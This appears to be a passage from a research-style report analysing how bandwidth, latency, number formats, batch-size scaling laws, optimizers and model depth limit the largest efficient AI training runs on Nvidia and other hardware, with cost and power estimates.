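Benchmarks on these systems are encouraging but far too small to test the calculation. Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3 on GB300 racks and kept 98.5% of the speed per GPU when it scaled from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, but an efficient cluster at the GB200 threshold would have 11 million GPUs. In the benchmark, traffic between experts and between pieces of a matrix stayed inside each rack, and the slower network between racks carried mainly gradients. At the threshold, each layer's matrices would be spread over about 48 racks, so the frequent all-reduces would also have to cross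 that network.

### Smaller number formats

These thresholds assume 16-bit numbers throughout. Developers increasingly train with 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on the H100 and GB200. If they also store and send everything in 8 bits, the network and memory carry twice as many numbers per second, and the threshold rises fourfold. If they only do the arithmetic in 8 bits and keep moving 16-bit numbers, the chips compute faster while data moves at the same speed, and the threshold falls to a sixteenth. They could also send activations in 8 bits but add up gradients in 16, since rounding errors accumulate in long sums. The two effects then cancel, and the threshold does not change.

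| Node | 8-bit arithmetic and data (FLOP) | 8-bit arithmetic, 16-bit data (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 8e28 | 1e27 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 9e29 | 1e28 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 1e31 | 2e29 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 9e30 | 1e29 |

These figures, too, are calculations from bandwidth alone. Latency would limit efficient training to 3e30 FLOP or less in any format.

Rubin is an exception to the fourfold rule because its 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic, so its bandwidth threshold falls even with 8-bit data. Nvidia also rates the rack for training in 4-bit arithmetic, at almost nine times the 16-bit speed. With 4-bit arithmetic and 16-bit data, the threshold would drop to about 9e27 FLOP, below the H100's.

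Training can still be faster with 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, because the threshold is relative to peak speed and a chip that uses half of a much higher peak can do more work than before. But a chip's threshold depends on the number format. For an H100 cluster, it ranges from 1e27 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run, to 8e28 FLOP.

### What is on sale and what is planned

Nvidia lists the GB300 and Vera Rubin racks as available, though it describes Rubin as still ramping up to full production. Availability doesn't guarantee that a system is ready for the largest runs. In August 2025, when developers already had GB200 racks, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had completed a large training run on them, because the software was immature and the NVLink connections inside the rack kept failing.

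Larger groups are still only planned. Nvidia intends to put 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs in one rack in 2027 and to introduce optical NVLink connections in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs*. SemiAnalysis (2026) describes two announced systems that span several racks and use optical links, the Rubin Ultra NVL576 and the Feynman NVL1152. Nvidia originally used the name "NVL576" for the single rack of 144 GPUs. According to heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026), it was then counting the four pieces of silicon in each GPU.

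If the newer names count whole GPUs, a group of 576 would raise the bandwidth threshold 64-fold over a group of 72 with the same chips and cards, and a group of 1,152 would raise it 256-fold. But bandwidth is no longer the main problem at that point. Nvidia's 2025 specifications for the 144-GPU rack, reported in Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*, already imply that the smallest efficient multiplication would take under 2 microseconds with 8-bit numbers throughout.

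Bigger groups could still help by reducing delays. In Epoch AI's latency model, an all-reduce over InfiniBand takes 10 microseconds longer each time the number of participating nodes doubles, so fewer, larger nodes would save time. Direct connections between all nodes would eliminate this increase but would make the network much more complicated. Better software can also help. Meta said the communication library it wrote to train Llama 3.1 saved tens of microseconds.

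Google has linked AI chips in large groups for years. Its Ironwood TPUs, announced in 2025, come in pods of up to 9,216 chips. A pod is not directly comparable with an NVLink rack, because each chip connects only to its neighbors and a message may have to pass through several other chips.

### The cost of reaching the threshold

The price of a cluster large enough to reach the threshold has risen along with the threshold. The 16 million GTX 580 cards in Epoch AI's simulated run of 1e26 FLOP would have cost about $5 billion. Patel and Nishball put the full cost of an H100 node at $250,000 and of a GB200 rack at $3.9 million, including networking and storage. At those prices, the 307,000 nodes at the H100 threshold would cost $77 billion, and the 153,000 racks at the GB200 threshold about $600 billion. The GB200 chips alone would draw 13 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that all data centers in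 the United States averaged a little over 20 gigawatts in 2024.

Larger runs would cost even more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 1e30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at the September 2024 rental price of $3.50 per H100-hour. Hardware has since become cheaper. Patel and Nishball assume an ownership cost of $1.42 per H100-hour, which excludes a rental company's margin, and estimate that a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100. The GB200 is 2.5 times as fast at 16-bit precision, so on these figures a run of 1e30 FLOP would cost about $250 billion at peak speed, or $630 billion at 40% utilization.

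Even that understates what a developer would have to raise, because the hourly cost spreads the purchase over years of use, while a three-month run needs all the chips at once. At peak speed, performing 1e30 FLOP in three months would take 51 million GB200s, in racks costing $2.7 trillion. In August 2024, Epoch AI was more hopeful about a smaller run, estimating that the hardware for 2e29 FLOP would cost about $200 billion by 2030, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and steady improvement in chips. It expected power and chip production to become obstacles long before latency.

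If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, raising the threshold tenfold delays the loss of efficiency by about 1.4 years, from mid-2028 to around the end of 2029. With GB300 or Rubin racks and low latency, the loss would come later still. By then, limits on money and electricity are more likely than data movement to stop the growth in compute.

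## How much does the answer depend on the way models are trained?

All the thresholds so far depend on assumptions about batch size and model depth, and in 2024 there was little evidence for either. Researchers have since measured usable batch sizes much more carefully. Their results suggest that the 2e28 FLOP threshold for H100s is too low, probably by a factor of about ten.

### Why batch size and depth matter so much

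In the bandwidth formula, the threshold is proportional to (b / L)², where b is batch size and L is depth. If a developer can double the batch, twice as many data-parallel copies can stay busy, because each node still needs the same minimum number of tokens at a time. The larger cluster can train a larger model, whose bigger matrices can occupy more nodes. These increases level off when the model is twice as large and the cluster and training run are each four times as large.

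Extra depth lowers the threshold. Twice as many layers allow twice as many pipeline stages, but the pipeline then needs twice as many microbatches to stay full, which halves the number of data-parallel copies. If the parameter count stays the same, each layer's matrices are also half as large and split into half as many pieces. The largest cluster that can train the model efficiently is then half as big, and the threshold falls to a quarter of its previous value.

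The hand calculation keeps batch size and depth fixed, but in practice both grow with the run. If batch size grows as T^x and depth as T^y, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that the whole formula must be raised to the power 1 / (1 − 2α), where α = x − y. In their baseline, α is about 0.03, so the correction is small. With α = 0.2, a change that would otherwise raise the threshold tenfold raises it 46-fold. At α = 0.5 there would be no threshold, because batches would grow fast enough to keep any cluster busy.

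### Where the 2024 batch size came from

The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all possible text. Doubling a small batch removes so much noise that training needs only about half as many steps. Once the estimate is precise, more tokens add little. McCandlish and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed that one step at batch size b improves the model by

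ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise / b),

where ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch. They took b_noise, the size that gives half of that improvement, as the critical batch size. In their experiments it rose as the model's loss (its prediction error) fell, and models of different sizes with the same loss had the same critical batch size.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also argue from information theory that the closer a model's predictions are to the true distribution of text, the more samples it takes to detect the remaining errors. The critical batch size should therefore be inversely proportional to the reducible loss, the part of the error that a better model could remove. For models trained by the Chinchilla law, reducible loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power −1/6, so the critical batch size should grow roughly as compute to the power 1/6. A thousand times as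 much compute would then allow a batch only 3.2 times as large.

The simulation starts with a batch size of 4.2 million tokens at 3e23 FLOP, roughly the figures for GPT-3, and increases it with the 1/6 power of training compute, reaching 27 million tokens at 2e28 FLOP. A dense model trained with 2e28 FLOP needs about 260 trillion tokens, or 9.7 million steps, so a three-month run has to complete a step every 0.8 seconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred the exponent of 1/6 from two other results instead of fitting it to measured batch sizes.

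### Rival scaling laws

Two batch-size laws published in 2024 were measured directly on language models, and both allow much larger batches. In *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), Bi and colleagues found that the best batch size grows as compute to the power 0.33. Under that law, the simulated threshold rises from 2e28 to 3e33 FLOP, and the latency wall could rise as high as 3e36 FLOP. A run of that size would use more energy than the whole world does in a year. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this law rather optimistic, partly because Bi and colleagues trained many of their models on more text than the Chinchilla law recommends.

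*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang et al., 2024), published days before Epoch AI's estimate, defines the critical batch size as the point where a model needs 20% more text to reach the same loss. For a 302-million-parameter model, this size grew as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. It barely changed when the researchers varied model size and kept the amount of text fixed. When Epoch AI put this law into its simulation, the threshold rose to about 3e30 FLOP.

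The most thorough later measurement supports Zhang and colleagues. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained about 400 models at the chip company Cerebras, with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters and up to 549 billion tokens. For each batch size they fitted a curve of loss against training tokens, then read off how much text each batch size needed to reach a given loss. The results fit

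D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit),

where D_min is the smallest amount of text that reaches the target. By this definition, a run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum text. The critical batch size itself followed

B_crit = 0.0471 × D_min^0.462,

in sequences of 2,048 tokens. It depended on the amount of text, and neither compute nor loss predicted it as well across models of different sizes. That contradicts the assumption behind the 2024 baseline. For models trained by the Chinchilla law, an exponent of 0.462 in tokens equals about 0.23 in compute, compared with 1/6 in the baseline and 0.33 in Bi and colleagues' law.

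Zhang and colleagues' law gives similar results when converted to the same definition, even though they used different data, shorter sequences and a different learning-rate schedule. Bergsma and colleagues also checked their law against two runs of the 3.3-billion-parameter model, which implied a critical batch size of 4,610 sequences, compared with the law's prediction of about 4,240. But a run of 2e28 FLOP would use about 470 times as much text as their longest run, and the law's exponent is not fully settled. When they refitted the law with their larger runs included, the exponent was about 0.5.

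The table compares these laws for dense models on H100s. The last column is a new calculation that combines the bandwidth formula with the simulation's rule for depth.

| Batch size rule | Batch at 2e28 FLOP (tokens) | Threshold in the simulation (FLOP) | Threshold from the formula (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4.2 million | – | 1e27 |
| 2024 baseline | 27 million | 2e28 | 3e28 |
| Bergsma and colleagues, 20% more text | 88 million | – | 5e29 |
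| Zhang and colleagues, 20% more text | 105 million | 3e30 | 8e29 |
| Bergsma and colleagues, twice the text | 440 million | – | 3e31 |
| Bi and colleagues | 530 million | 3e33 | 4e32 |

The highest thresholds assume batches so large that they waste compute, and utilization doesn't measure this waste. At the critical batch size as Bergsma and colleagues define it, every GPU may be busy, but half of the arithmetic would be unnecessary with a smaller batch. Doing 20% more arithmetic than necessary wastes about as much compute as the 80% utilization criterion allows, so the rows with a 20% excess are the fairest comparison with the original 2e28. The 3e33 threshold is hard to believe because, under Bi and colleagues' law, it requires batches of about 26 billion tokens, nearly four times the critical batch size that Bergsma and colleagues' law predicts.

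One result suggests that batches may have to be smaller. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill et al., 2025) measured the critical batch size at different points during the training of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It started near zero, rose quickly and then leveled off. If it also levels off in much longer runs, training on more text will eventually stop allowing larger batches. The larger OLMo model is only about 1/1,800 the size of the one at the threshold, so this result is more a reason for caution about batch growth than a forecast.

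### Different optimizers

These laws mostly describe training with AdamW, the standard optimizer, which scales the update to each parameter separately. Newer optimizers treat a weight matrix as a whole. Muon evens out the update across the matrix's directions, and SOAP rotates the gradient to separate correlated parameters before applying an AdamW-style update. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubted that methods using more information about the shape of the loss would ever be practical for frontier runs, but noted that they could greatly increase the critical batch size.

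Such methods now work at a moderate scale. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) reports that Muon needs less extra training text than AdamW at very large batch sizes. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, about 1/3,200 the size of the model at the threshold.

Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia went further in July 2026. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, they trained sparse models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for each token, on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Their standard batch was 25 million tokens, already close to the 2024 baseline for a run of 2e28 FLOP. With Muon, they tripled it to 75 million on a 30-billion-parameter model. Average scores in coding, math and commonsense reasoning changed by about a point or less, though the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 58.2 to 55.6. AdamW did worse when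 they doubled its batch, but they had not retuned several of its settings. Training with Muon and SOAP was also stable at a batch of 100 million tokens, but they give no benchmark scores for those runs.

The largest of these runs took about 5e22 FLOP, 1/400,000 of the threshold. The gap matters less than its size implies, because nearly all the evidence suggests that longer runs can use larger batches. If a batch of 75 million tokens works for 3 trillion tokens of text, it should also work for 260 trillion. If the batch stays at 75 million tokens while models keep getting deeper, the formula gives a threshold of about 1e29 FLOP.

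The models were sparse, however, and sparse models may tolerate larger batches than dense ones. In the 72-billion-parameter model, each token goes to 6 of 512 experts, so each expert receives about 1% of the batch on average. Muon and SOAP also need whole weight matrices for each update. When a matrix is split across many GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange data that the 2024 model doesn't include, though only once per step.

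Together, the measurements best support a threshold of a few times 1e29 FLOP for dense models on H100s. The threshold would reach 3e30 FLOP only if Zhang and colleagues' law held far beyond the range they measured.

### A plan for 5e28 FLOP

In October 2025, Epoch AI described how a developer could do a 5e28 FLOP training run, more than twice the 2024 threshold, across 23 data centers in the eastern United States. The data centers would together draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 51,000 GB200 racks. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, with 4 trillion active for each token, and would train on 2,000 trillion tokens.

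Epoch AI takes its batch size from Bergsma and colleagues' law, which gives 1.1 billion tokens. The run then needs about 1.8 million steps, so each step can take up to 4.8 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days. The sites would use data parallelism, sending only gradients to each other around a 4,800-kilometer ring of optical fiber. With links of 6 petabits per second, the exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, less than 5% of a step. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $150 billion for the racks.

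The plan depends heavily on that batch size. For a dense run of 5e28 FLOP, the 2024 baseline allows only 31 million tokens, about 1/35 as many. A step could then take only 0.13 seconds, less than the exchange between sites. The baseline allows larger batches for sparse models, and would allow about 130 million tokens for this one. Steps would then last 0.57 seconds, and the exchange could add up to 39% to the training time.

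The plan doesn't contradict the 2024 model, because Epoch AI treats coordination within each site as a solved problem. Epoch AI also assumes 30% MFU based on past training runs, whereas the 2024 model is meant to calculate utilization. The older formula can supply part of the missing calculation. If the racks use 8-bit arithmetic and 16-bit data, each needs at least 1,250 tokens at a time to keep its memory from becoming the bottleneck. If no matrix is split across racks, a batch of 130 million tokens would be just enough to keep the plan's 51,000 racks busy. A batch of 1.1 billion could supply about 440,000 racks, and a batch of 31 million only about 12,000.

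So the two analyses are compatible and differ mainly in batch size. But the plan does not account for the extra text and compute needed to train at the critical batch size. By Bergsma and colleagues' definition, a run at that size needs roughly twice as much of both as a run with much smaller batches to reach the same loss.

### Depth

The 2024 model's rule for depth has weaker support than its rule for batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found no good research on how depth should grow, so they fitted a curve to the models from the Chinchilla study:

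L ≈ 3.67 × (N_p / 10⁶)^0.27.

The fit is close, but it describes only the model shapes the Chinchilla researchers chose. They did not test whether other depths would have worked better. Epoch AI calls the fit weak evidence at best.

The simulation uses a related rule with a different constant. For a 13-trillion-parameter model, the fitted curve gives about 305 layers, while the simulation gives nearly 600 blocks. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph attribute the mismatch to attention layers, which the toy model leaves out. With 305 blocks, the formula's threshold would be about four times as high. If developers could stop at 100 blocks and only widen the layers, the threshold would reach about 6e30 FLOP even with 2024 batch sizes. Epoch AI considers this less likely than larger batches, since nobody has measured how much performance such a shallow model would lose.

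### Sparsity, training text and run length

Sparsity raises the formula's threshold only if it lets the batch grow faster than the square root of the sparsity factor. The simulation assumes growth at exactly that rate, without direct evidence. Khona and colleagues give a reason to doubt this assumption. Each expert processes only a small share of the batch, but the parts of the model that all tokens share process the whole batch and may limit its size. If sparsity did not allow larger batches, the formula's threshold would be 1/18 as high for a model with a sparsity factor of 18, like the one in Epoch AI's plan.

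Developers now often train on far more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI's plan uses 500 tokens per active parameter instead of the recommended 20. For the same compute, the model is smaller and training takes more steps, and both make the work harder to divide among GPUs. If batch size and depth stayed fixed, the threshold would fall to 1/25 of its value. But more text also raises the critical batch size, and smaller models have fewer layers. Using Bergsma and colleagues' law for batch size and the simulation's rule for depth, the threshold falls only to about a third of its value. Training on less text than the Chinchilla law recommends would raise the threshold, but Epoch AI rejects this because the model would be worse for the same compute.

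The threshold also grows with the square of the training time, so a nine-month run, about the longest that Epoch AI thinks makes economic sense, would have a threshold nine times as high as that of a three-month run. Under the original estimate, the nine-month threshold would be about 2e29 FLOP.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The 2024 model covers only pretraining, in which the whole cluster trains on a fixed body of text. Developers also spend compute on reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and on generating synthetic training text. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a 10-gigawatt cluster to go to these uses and calls them easier to parallelize. Many copies of a model can generate answers at the same time without exchanging gradients. Epoch AI therefore treats its all-pretraining run as a worst case.

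A developer could thus use well over 2e28 FLOP on a model while its pretraining stayed below the threshold. If half the compute went to generating text and attempts at tasks, for example, a total of 4e28 FLOP would include only 2e28 of pretraining. But reinforcement learning also has sequential steps, since the model must finish a round of attempts before it can learn from them. The 2024 model does not estimate how much those delays would matter.
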